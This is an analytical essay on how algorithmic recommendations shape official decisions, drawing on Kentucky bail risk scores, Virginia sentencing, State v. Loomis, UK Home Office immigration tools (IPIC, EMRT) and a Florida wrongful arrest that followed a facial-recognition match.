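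Those 15 points overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also made some judges consider risk levels they had previously ignored. To exclude that second effect, Albright compared cases just on either side of each cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation only for those with 13. At the lower cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same.

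| Gap in release without money bail between cases just below and just above the cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate: only the label differs | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high: the label differs, and after the law the recommendation too | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

Before the law required judges to consult the risk level, the gap at the lower cut-off was 80% as large as it was afterwards, which suggests that judges were already consulting it in about 80% of cases. If they began consulting it in the other 20% because of the law, that could account for some of the 6.2-point change at the upper cut-off. The label's own effect there was at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8), so those cases could explain up to a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The recommendation therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points.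 Judges released without money bail only 16% of defendants who scored 14 points, so this is a relative increase of roughly 30% to 40%. An earlier draft of Albright (2024) put it at 50%.

A second test looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no points on the risk score. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

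Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median Kentucky judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overriding the recommendation about two times in three. This low agreement rate understates the advice's influence, which was still considerable, because judges would have released even fewer of these defendants if they had not received it.

### Protection from blame

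The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though most of them already knew the risk levels, which suggests it did more than inform them. Albright's explanation is that a mistake does less harm to a judge who följowed the recommendation. Judges may face public anger when someone they release commits a crime. Mistaken detentions go unnoticed, because nobody can tell whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well.

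In Albright's model, a judge compares two expected losses. The expected loss from release is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame the judge would face. The expected loss from money bail is the chance that the defendant cannot pay multiplied by whatever the judge loses by keeping someone in jail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of misconduct is 20% and the blame is 10, while money bail has a 50% chance of leading to detention, at a loss of 3. The expected loss is then 2 for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If some of the blame shifts to the legislature's recommendation, reducing the judge's share from 10 to 7, the expected loss from release falls to 1.4 and the judge chooses release, even though the defendant's risk of misconduct hasn't changed.

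Albright cites New York City judges who routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. Blame can also push officials toward detention. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not fit his risk assessment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then went back to normal soon afterwards. This fits the blame explanation, but elected judges also tend to become harsher as a vote approaches, so some might have detained more people whatever the tool recommended.

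The Kentucky results are also consistent with fear of blame as the explanation, but they don't prove it. Some judges may have complied because they knew from the statute what the legislature wanted. Others may have followed the default because departing from it took slightly more effort, though giving a two-word reason is not much work. Albright does show that the recommendation had an effect of its own, whichever of these motives produced it.

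Similar but weaker evidence comes from US immigration detention. Albright describes a study by David Hausman in which the immigration agency's release rate fell by half after it removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes.

### Differences between judges, over time and by race

Kentucky's judges varied widely, which a statewide average doesn't show. Stevenson and Doleac found that some released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. Studies of other courts find a similar split. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), court staff and judges hold mixed opinions of risk scores, and some use them in hearings much more than others.

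Judges who resist advice are not always protecting defendants from a bad tool. According to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that local judges in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. An appeals court agreed that the county's bail system violated the Constitution because decisions were arbitrary in practice.

Kentucky's law changed bail decisions more than it changed how many defendants got out of jail before trial. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share who got out, with or without paying, rose only from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. One likely reason is that some defendants whom judges now released without requiring money would previously have paid bail.

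Even this gain disappeared within a couple of years, and the release rate fell below its level before the reform. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the law's effects, found that judges had returned to their old habits, according to The Intercept (2020). Albright's data end in June 2013, shortly before Kentucky replaced the checklist with another tool. The 30% to 40% estimate therefore covers only the law's first two years and does not show how judges respond to a recommendation they have had for a decade.

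Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of the judges' resistance to elections. Kentucky's judges must win elections to keep their jobs, and voters are more likely to notice a crime by someone on release than the jailing of someone harmless. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and two governors in a row supported reform, jail populations fell sharply after a new bail law that included a risk tool. The law also made many other changes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

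Kentucky also took the decision away from judges for some low-level arrestees, whom it released automatically without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the programme reduced their total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants. The Intercept describes a 2019 study that found judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Albright's 2024 draft reports that the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew after the law. The April 2025 version does not report results by race.

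The racial gap can widen if individual judges apply the recommendation unequally. It can also widen if the judges who follow the advice most work in counties with few Black residents, which is possible given the large differences between judges. The result for a Black defendant is the same, but the state would have to examine how each judge uses overrides in the first case and persuade whole courts to follow the recommendation in the second. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff discretion produced smaller racial gaps than the score alone would have.

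### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia used a score later, after conviction. Its legislature asked for a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders least likely to reoffend, so that judges could give them probation or a shorter jail term instead of the guideline sentence. The state adopted the tool in 2002 for drug, larceny and fraud offences. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of eligible offenders who received one of these lighter penalties barely changed, from 34% to 33%. The median judge gave a lighter penalty to only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for one.

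The tool changed who received which sentence, although these totals don't show it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. These effects offset each other in the average.

Judges consistently departed from the tool by being lenient to young offenders, whom it scored as high risk, and they used the scores less over time. The published version of the study (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment, and suggests that judges were pursuing aims other than preventing new crimes. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may accept that the risk is high but think a young person deserves less punishment, in which case the override is not a failed prediction.

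This defence is weaker for bail, where the law directs judges to consider mainly the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail cases. Most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. If that result held everywhere, the case for leaving judges free to reject the advice would be poor.

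### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

This did not hold in Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai, Greiner and colleagues ran a randomised trial. In randomly selected cases, they gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment before the first decision on release. In the other cases, the judge decided without it. The assessment, which more than 40 US counties use, adds up points for nine risk factors. In Dane County, it came with a recommendation about cash bail.

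*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial as finding that giving the judge the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. The result may differ from Kentucky's because the advice was different. Kentucky's recommendation was backed by statute and called for releasing nearly three times as many people without money bail as before. The trial also tested the score and recommendation together, so it could not separate their effects as Albright did.

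Members of the same team later examined whether the advice had made decisions more accurate. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, but random assignment partly solves this problem. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend, so if the judge releases fewer of them in one group, the judge must be detaining correspondingly more. The same reasoning applies to people who would not offend. The researchers could therefore compare the number of errors in the two groups without identifying every error.

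They found no improvement in the judge's decisions about cash bail. They also found that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made with or without its advice. The two bail studies cover different courts and tools and measure performance differently, so neither refutes the other.

### When the score itself is arbitrary

Two models can be equally accurate overall but score the same person differently, so which score that person gets is close to arbitrary. Lee and colleagues tested whether such differences affected admissions decisions at a selective US university in 2021–22. They built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different past data and randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applicants. They did not tell the officers about the uncertainty in the scores.

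The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Among these applicants, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, an effect that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Larger differences between the scores did not consistently produce larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers treated the score as one input among many.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. The margin of error includes an increase of up to about 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed got in, so an increase of that size would raise their chances by more than a quarter, close to the lower end of the relative effect in Kentucky.

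The officers could also set the score aside easily because they had essays, recommendation letters and school records, and no score triggered a default. A Kentucky judge, by contrast, had a few minutes on the phone and a recommendation from the legislature. The experiment therefore supports giving officials their own evidence and not showing them recommendations, but it does not show that experts in general can resist advice.

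### State v. Loomis and the written warning

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on a different safeguard in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when explaining the prison sentence. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not examine how COMPAS had produced the scores. He argued that this violated his right to due process.

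The court upheld the sentence in 2016 but attached conditions to further use of the tool. A score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning to the judge that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders, and that the tool needs regular monitoring and updating.

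The court's distinction is hard to apply in practice. Judges may use the score to help decide whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community, but for many defendants that is the same question as whether to send them to prison.

None of the experiments above tested a written warning, so its effect is unknown. It might help a judge who would otherwise take a high score for a fact about the defendant. It might also weaken the protection from blame, since a judge who relied on the score despite the warning would have a poorer excuse. But a judge cannot learn from the warning how far to discount the score in a particular case. A Kentucky judge who asked why a defendant was high risk could learn that seven of the points came from one pending charge, and could then ask about that charge. A judge using COMPAS cannot check the score this way because the method is secret, even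 if the warning discloses that secrecy.

The warning is also meant for judges who trust the tool too much. But in Kentucky, release without money bail rose even for defendants who were obviously low risk, so excessive trust in the prediction cannot explain the whole effect. If judges follow advice because it shields them from blame, or because a legislature has endorsed it, doubts about its accuracy may not change their decisions much.

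Requiring judges to give independent reasons has a similar weakness. A criminal case nearly always contains facts that could support a harsher or a more lenient outcome, so a judge influenced by the score can still give reasons that never mention it. Kentucky's experience with "flight risk" suggests that a duty to give reasons may be easy to satisfy.

The Supreme Court accepted the sentencing judge's word that the scores had made no difference. The judge may well have been right, but a judge looking back on a single sentence has no good way of knowing whether the score changed it, and neither does the court that hears the appeal. Near Kentucky's upper cut-off, the recommendation changed about one decision in twenty, and Albright needed a change in the law and tens of thousands of cases to detect it.

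## Immigration enforcement in the United Kingdom: recommendations that are easier to accept than to reject

The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what its staff should do next about migrants it may be able to detain or remove. Staff can accept or reject each recommendation. Albright used court records from Kentucky, but the public evidence on IPIC consists mainly of redacted training manuals and official letters that campaigners obtained through freedom of information requests. These documents show that the tool makes accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it, but they don't show what staff would have done without the recommendation.

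### How IPIC selects a case

IPIC uses "business rules", each a set of conditions that include or exclude people and lead to a suggested action. The Home Office keeps the real conditions secret, but a hypothetical rule might include everyone who has lost a final appeal and reports to an office in Leeds, exclude anyone with a new application under consideration, and suggest that a caseworker discuss voluntary departure with the rest.

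The Home Office described the process to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a rule first searches the widest possible pool of records. Managers can narrow the results to suit current priorities, and the tool ranks the remaining cases by priority. Users can also filter people by ten criteria, including location, according to *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* by Privacy International, a London campaign group that has investigated the tool since 2023.

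Home Office staff write IPIC's rules themselves, and unlike the Allegheny model, IPIC does not learn from past cases. Someone who knew a rule could therefore check by hand whether it applied to a particular migrant. But even a correctly applied rule can pick out the wrong person if the record is wrong. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that IPIC uses information about detention, health, vulnerabilities and GPS monitoring, and that immigration records had already shown the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in thousands of cases.

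The Home Office and Privacy International disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says the tool suggests which case a caseworker should take up next. The department denies that IPIC recommends whether to grant an application, release someone on bail or set particular bail conditions. Privacy International points to training materials that mention recommendations about bail conditions, "returns" (removals from the country) and the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens could keep their right to live in the UK after Brexit.

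Both descriptions could be accurate. A rule might bring up the files of people whose bail conditions are due for review without suggesting an outcome. But the Home Office also told the ICO that accepting a recommendation means "the immigration action is appropriate". By that account, the caseworker is judging a proposed action as well as the order in which to open files.

### What a caseworker does with a recommendation

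The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023) is a guide for staff who deal with migrants who must report to the authorities. Its nine short lessons follow the order of the work. The user selects a region, opens a task from a list, then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold. A separate lesson covers changing a decision.

Officials can accept an IPIC recommendation with a click, but they must also write an explanation to reject one. Privacy International argues that officials with heavy targets and a backlog will therefore approve recommendations without examining them. Extra typing made people reject fewer suggestions in the emissions experiment, but Kentucky's judges could meet a similar requirement with two words. The burden in IPIC depends on how much explanation managers expect and how many recommendations each caseworker must review.

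Asking caseworkers to explain rejections is useful because the explanations can show the people who write the rules what went wrong. But acceptances need no explanation, so an auditor cannot tell whether the caseworker read the whole file or only clicked the button. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference in effort and give the auditor something to check.

Staff also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. This may have an innocent explanation, since changing an acceptance in IPIC would not undo an action that someone had already taken because of it. But it leaves staff less time to correct a wrongful acceptance, which is more likely to hurt the migrant than a wrongful rejection. A caseworker who is unsure can place the case on hold instead of accepting or rejecting the recommendation.

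Several of the manuals have separate versions for managers, and the last lesson in the 2023 guide covers management information reports. These reports could reveal an office that accepts every recommendation, but they could also discourage rejections if managers ask questions only about those. In its freedom of information reply, the Home Office described a separate annual check of a random sample of data from its rules and features. That check can catch a rule that selects the wrong people, but it would not show whether staff accept the results without looking. To find that out, a manager would have to review the original files again for a sample of accepted recommendations.

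### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office says IPIC saves staff from searching for the next file, so they can spend more time on the cases. It says there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encourages staff to reject one when the action is inappropriate. A person reviews every recommendation that would lead to a decision affecting a migrant. Staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in the main casework system to start it. The Home Office also says staff would consider the same factors if they chose the cases by hand.

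The strongest of these points is that carrying out a recommendation is a separate step from accepting it. Accepting is easier on the IPIC screen, but an official who accepts a recommendation and then carries it out may do more work in total than one who rejects it and types a sentence. The extra step could also catch a mistake if a second official reads the file afresh, but it probably would not if the same official copies the accepted action into another system a few minutes later.

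Staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, which removes one source of pressure. They are still under pressure to finish cases, and a caseworker who is behind can save time by not reading closely. The Home Office could support its claim that staff are encouraged to reject recommendations by publishing how often they reject those from each rule, and why. A high rejection rate would be good evidence that staff do not simply approve whatever appears, though a low rate would not prove that they do.

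### Reviewing GPS tags

A second Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), deals with people on immigration bail, who live outside detention on conditions that can include wearing a GPS ankle tag. Every three months, the Home Office reviews whether tracking someone is still appropriate. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* explains that the EMRT first calculated a "harm score", which determined the minimum time the person would spend on an ankle tag. It then recommended whether the person should keep the tag or move to a "non-fitted" device, which the person carries instead of wearing.

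The second option is also intrusive. According to Medical Justice's *Annual review of GPS tagging in the immigration system, 2023*, people who had used these devices told researchers that the devices vibrated at random up to ten times a day, sometimes into the evening. Anyone who failed to scan a finger within about a minute had breached their bail conditions, and the Home Office would review the breach.

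Both recommendations kept the person under electronic monitoring, and the review forms followed the same pattern. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists three versions of the form, titled for people whose monitoring continues, people already on a non-fitted device and people suitable for one. None is titled for ending monitoring. An official could still end it, but had to think of that option without the tool suggesting it. This made it easy to treat a review of whether to monitor someone as a choice between two devices.

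The harm score could also determine the outcome of a review before it began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score sets a minimum of 12 months on an ankle tag. Reviews after three, six and nine months would come too early for a move to another device. An official who follows the rule would keep the tag on each time, and the file would then contain three human decisions that agree with the tool, although the score had determined all three at the start.

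Privacy International (2025) reports the results of 1,768 quarterly reviews between May and August 2023.

| Result of the review | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person stays on an ankle tag | 1,542 | 87.2% |
| Person moves to a non-fitted device | 210 | 11.9% |
| Monitoring ends | 16 | 0.9% |

The table gives officials' decisions but not the tool's recommendations, so it cannot show how often the two agreed, and the last row does not prove that officials deferred to the tool. The same figures could reflect frequent or rare disagreement. If the tool had recommended a non-fitted device for 600 people, officials would have overridden it at least 390 times, mostly to keep people on the more restrictive ankle tag. If it had recommended one for exactly the 210 people who moved, officials would have departed from it only in the 16 cases where they ended monitoring.

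Officials might also have made the same decisions without the tool. The Immigration Act 2016 requires electronic monitoring for people on bail who face deportation, unless it is impractical or would breach their human rights. An official who thought neither exception applied had to continue the monitoring, whatever the EMRT recommended. The low figure is consistent with deference to the tool, but also with a strict law or with officials who were already cautious.

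Comparing decisions before and after August 2023, when the Home Office says it stopped using the EMRT, could help separate these explanations. If officials ended monitoring much more often in the following months, under the same law and for similar people, that would suggest the tool had made them less likely to do so. Privacy International doubts that use stopped then and cites a 2024 letter about a review. But the review's date is redacted, so it may have taken place before August 2023.

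### The regulator's 2024 notice

The ICO first considered IPIC in a dispute over access to documents about the tool. In October 2023, someone asked the Home Office for its latest assessment of the tool's privacy risks, the training materials and the screens that caseworkers see. The Home Office withheld the training materials and screens completely, then released redacted versions a year later, after the requester had complained and the ICO had formally demanded a response. The Home Office now cites the training materials to show that accepting a recommendation does not trigger any action, while Privacy International cites them to show that rejecting one takes more effort.

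The remaining question was whether the Home Office could keep the redactions. It argued that migrants who knew how the tool ranked cases could ensure their own cases were given very low priority and so escape enforcement. The requester replied that people cannot tell how a tool reaches a recommendation just from knowing what it recommends. To manipulate it, they would need to know the weight of each factor and be able to change the facts.

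In November 2024 the ICO sided with the Home Office, and found that the public interest favoured secrecy. The law required only that disclosure "would be likely" to harm immigration control, and the ICO had read the withheld text and some confidential examples. The Home Office's argument is convincing for the exact conditions in a rule, at least where they concern something a migrant can change, but weaker for a plain list of the actions IPIC can recommend. The argument also depends on the assumption that a low enough priority can amount to escaping enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's assurance that IPIC "merely" recommends which case to prioritise.

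The ICO accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool, was not trained and did no profiling. It also accepted that staff were encouraged to reject unsuitable recommendations and had to take a separate step before any action. It based these findings on the Home Office's explanations and the user guides. The case was about redactions, so the ICO did not need to examine a sample of decisions and did not do so. It set aside most of the requester's data protection arguments as not directly relevant. The decision notice is therefore good evidence of how the Home Office intends IPIC to work, but weak evidence of how carefully staff review its recommendations.

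The statement that IPIC did no profiling is the most doubtful. According to Privacy International's complaint, the Home Office acknowledged in its own data protection impact assessment (a study of a system's risks to the people whose data it uses) that IPIC involves profiling. The requester had asked the ICO why the Home Office considered the tool to be profiling "with a significant legal or other impact". The ICO quoted the question in its notice but did not explain how it fitted with the finding of no profiling.

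UK data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. A system does not have to learn from data to do this, so IPIC could be profiling people even though it "is not trained". A rule that lists everyone whose visa expired in March hardly evaluates anyone, but one that ranks people by how easily the Home Office could remove them probably does. The Home Office told the ICO that the factors caseworkers use include "what barriers exist for a person", which sounds closer to the second kind of rule, but only the redacted conditions could show whether IPIC profiles people.

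### The 2025 complaint

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint with the ICO about both tools. It asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using them to process personal data in immigration enforcement. Privacy International estimates that the tools have probably made recommendations about tens of thousands of people.

The best-known claim in Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* is that the Home Office "may in certain cases" be making solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that nobody meaningfully reviews. UK law restricted such decisions when the group complained, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed the rules. Proving that the Home Office made such decisions would require evidence that officials accepted particular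 recommendations without really considering them. The manuals make this plausible, but they cannot show that it happened in any given case.

The ICO could uphold several of Privacy International's other claims even if caseworkers reviewed every recommendation carefully. Privacy International says the Home Office carried out no data protection impact assessment for the EMRT. It also says the Home Office reused data collected for other purposes, kept some of it for too long and failed to tell migrants clearly what the tools do. These claims are also easier to test, because they mostly concern what the Home Office wrote down, published or stored.

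Computer Weekly reported after the filing that the ICO was investigating. The complaint appeared to be undecided in early December 2026, more than 15 months after the filing, and Privacy International's page about it still gives no outcome. This is slow but not unusual for such a case. Privacy International had also prompted an earlier dispute, over a pilot that put GPS ankle tags on up to 600 migrants (ICO, 2024). The ICO began discussing that pilot with the Home Office in August 2022 and issued an enforcement notice about 19 months later, in March 2024, after finding that the Home Office had failed to assess the privacy risks sufficiently.

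The head of the regulator, Information Commissioner John Edwards, resigned in June 2026, and a deputy, Paul Arnold, temporarily took over the role, according to *The ICO at a turning point*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. IPIC is still among the immigration tools that the government is testing or using, according to *Automated Discrimination*, Chiusi's (2026) study for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group.

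### What a migrant can find out or contest

Anyone can make a subject access request for a copy of the information the Home Office holds about them, as the ICO pointed out in its 2024 notice. But a migrant would first have to suspect that IPIC had played a part in their case, and Privacy International says the Home Office does not give people clear information about the tool. The reply might reveal a wrong address or immigration status, but not necessarily which rule led to the person being selected. The 2024 notice also allows the Home Office to withhold the conditions from anyone who makes a freedom of information request.

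Finding an error in the records may not be enough to get it corrected. In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a different system that border officers use to check travellers against watch lists. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes how wrong records led officers to detain people for extra checks. Under the previous system, a dedicated team had corrected errors in real time. When Helios replaced it in October 2024, this was no longer possible, and officers had no proper way to report mistakes. The Home Office told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify which record needed correcting.

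In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system only in October 2025. The officers in these cases had noticed the error and wanted to correct it, but their power to review the output did little to help the next officer who saw the same record. The reprimand does not cover IPIC's records, but IPIC would have the same problem if a caseworker rejected a recommendation without correcting the underlying mistake.

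A migrant can challenge some of the decisions that may follow a recommendation, such as detention, but this is different from challenging the recommendation itself. If the migrant has no right to stay, a court may find the detention lawful without considering why the Home Office chose that person over others in the same position. The selection rule can be unfair even when every fact in the file is right, and the officials who can see the whole list have the best evidence of unfairness.

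Migrants can also complain about the use of their data. The 2025 Act required organisations to have a procedure for such complaints by June 2026. If the Home Office rejects a complaint, the migrant can take it to the ICO, but Computer Weekly reports that campaigners accuse the ICO of filing away complaints "for information purposes only" when it rates the harm as low or moderate. A group such as Privacy International, with lawyers and several years of disclosed documents, has a much better chance of being heard than one migrant with a puzzling letter.

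Canada's immigration department sorts visitor visa applications differently. Since 2018 it has used software to identify routine applications, starting with online applications from China and India. The software can find a routine applicant eligible, and an officer then checks for problems such as a criminal record and makes the final decision. All other applications go to an officer for a full review, and the department says the software never refuses an application or recommends refusal. An officer who accepts the software's finding without checking it therefore benefits the applicant, whereas accepting an IPIC recommendation in the same way can lead to enforcement action.

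The Canadian system can still disadvantage applicants outside the routine group, because they may wait longer and officers might treat their placement as a warning. But Canada's government requires departments to publish impact assessments of such tools, so applicants can learn that the software exists and what it is allowed to decide. In Britain, it took a year of requests and a complaint to the regulator to obtain redacted copies of the IPIC manuals.

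## The arrest of Robert Dillon: how a face match can steer an investigation

Unlike IPIC, which recommends an official's next step, a police face search only offers a possible identity, but a name can redirect an investigation as effectively as a recommendation. In December 2023 a police officer in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, received the name of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. Eight months later a sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

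Dillon sued in June 2026. Most of the public information about the investigation comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights group and its co-counsel filed for him that July. The complaint gives one side of a pending case, and it makes some allegations on "information and belief", meaning his lawyers think they are true but cannot yet prove them.

### How a face search works

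A search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that often comes from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts its features into a set of numbers called a template. It compares this template with the template of each picture in a gallery, such as a collection of mugshots and driving licence photographs, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The operator receives a list of candidates, which may contain dozens or hundreds of faces. The right person may be far down the list or missing from it.

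The similarity score measures how close two templates are. Some systems express it as a percentage and others as a number up to 1,000. A "93% match" does not mean a 93% chance that the matched man is the culprit, because that chance also depends on how many other people would score as high and on whether the culprit is in the gallery.

The size of the gallery therefore matters a great deal. FACES, a system run by the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If one in a million pictures of innocent people scored 93% or more against a particular blurry still (an invented rate), a search of FACES would find about 38 of them. Even if the culprit's picture also scored that high, a picture chosen at random from this group would have less than a 3% chance of being the culprit's. If the culprit was not in the gallery, the search could still return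 a list of candidates, all of them innocent.

Poor images make errors more likely. Gallery photographs usually show a well-lit face looking straight at the camera, while security cameras often film people at an angle or in shadow. Guidance from a US forensic standards body, quoted in the complaint, says that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and that more may be needed in poor conditions. A person can compare the faces afterwards, but the complaint says that professional facial examiners have an average error rate of about 30% on simulated tasks.

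### From the restaurant to a name

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a girl under 12 told police that a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's had repeatedly asked her to leave with him. The next morning an officer watched the security footage and photographed the screen with his phone. The man had picked up an order that he hadn't placed at the counter. The ACLU infers that he ordered online or through the restaurant's app, which could have left a record of his phone number, email address or payment card.

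Scott O'Connell became the lead investigator on 9 November. The restaurant's manager told him that the man was a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times before. O'Connell searched booking photographs and the county's sex offender register, found no suspect, and sent pictures of the man to neighbouring agencies. The complaint alleges that he never asked the restaurant for ordering records or for footage of the man's earlier visits. He had five weeks to ask before the software produced a name, so deference to a match cannot explain why he did not ask at the start.

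James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, submitted the pictures to a face search and emailed O'Connell on 15 December. O'Connell's notes describe the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU believes that Walters searched with the phone photographs of the screen, or with pictures of similar quality, and did not tell O'Connell about their poor quality or the other candidates. It also believes that he did not describe the result as an investigative lead, meaning information that justifies further inquiry but is not enough evidence to act against a person. If so, O'Connell had Dillon's name and a high score but no way to judge how reliable the match was.

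It is also unclear which gallery Walters searched. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), published when Dillon sued, identified the Pinellas system. The July complaint refers only to "an FRT [facial recognition technology] database" and no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

### Evidence that pointed elsewhere

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. By Dillon's account, he denied everything and said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, only passed its exit on the highway. He also said that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. Dillon agreed to cooperate with his local police, then called them and the Jacksonville Beach police, and people at both departments told him the call sounded like a hoax or a scam. According to the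 complaint, O'Connell never recorded his conversation with Dillon in his file.

A denial alone is weak evidence, since guilty people also deny crimes. The scar was easier to check, because O'Connell could have looked for it in the footage. If the footage was too poor to show a scar of that size, it was also a poor basis for a face match.

In January O'Connell asked for licence plate records, a sensible way to test the match. An analyst searched the records for 1 to 3 November and found that no plate reader in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach, had recorded either of Dillon's two vehicles. This favoured Dillon, but its strength as evidence depends on how many of the county's roads have readers, and he could have travelled in another car.

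The manager's description of the man as a regular customer was stronger evidence. Dillon lived 300 miles away, so he was unlikely to be a regular at that McDonald's. O'Connell could have checked older footage to see whether the same man appeared in it. The complaint alleges that O'Connell never tried to reconcile the manager's description with Dillon's address.

### Why the lineup added so little

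On 10 January 2024, more than two months after the incident, another officer showed the manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The complaint says she did not witness the man's conversation with the girl, but she had probably noticed some of his behaviour, because she told O'Connell it had given her a "weird feeling". Police never showed the photographs to the girl. O'Connell had phoned her father the day before about a lineup and reached his voicemail.

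The manager's choice also conflicted with her own account. She knew the man's face because she thought he was a regular, but a regular was almost certainly not Dillon. If she was mistaken about his being a regular, there was less reason to trust her memory of his face.

Evidence corroborates an output only if it supports the same conclusion and was obtained independently of that output. The lineup was not independent of the face match, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage. Police choose the other photographs in a lineup to resemble the suspect, not the culprit. A witness who remembered the real culprit would therefore tend to find Dillon the closest of the six, even if he was innocent.

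Suppose police hold 200 lineups, and the suspect is guilty in half of them. Suppose also that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent suspect who resembles the culprit 40% of the time. They would then pick 60 guilty suspects and 40 innocent ones, so a pick would raise the probability of guilt only from 50% to 60%.

An investigator might wrongly assume that witnesses pick innocent suspects only 10% of the time. The rate would be 10% if witnesses chose somebody in 60% of the lineups without the culprit and spread their choices evenly over the six photographs. Under that assumption, the same pick would seem to raise the probability of guilt to 86%.

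| Invented example | Innocent lookalikes picked 40% of the time | Innocents wrongly assumed to be picked 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects picked, out of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Innocent suspects picked, out of 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Probability of guilt after a pick, starting from 50% | 60% | 86% |
| Probability of guilt after a pick, starting from 10% | 14% | 40% |

The last row matters because a 50% chance of guilt may be far too high a starting point for a name from a large gallery. If only one in ten suspects put in lineups is guilty, a suspect the witness picks is still more likely to be innocent than guilty, even under the mistaken assumption.

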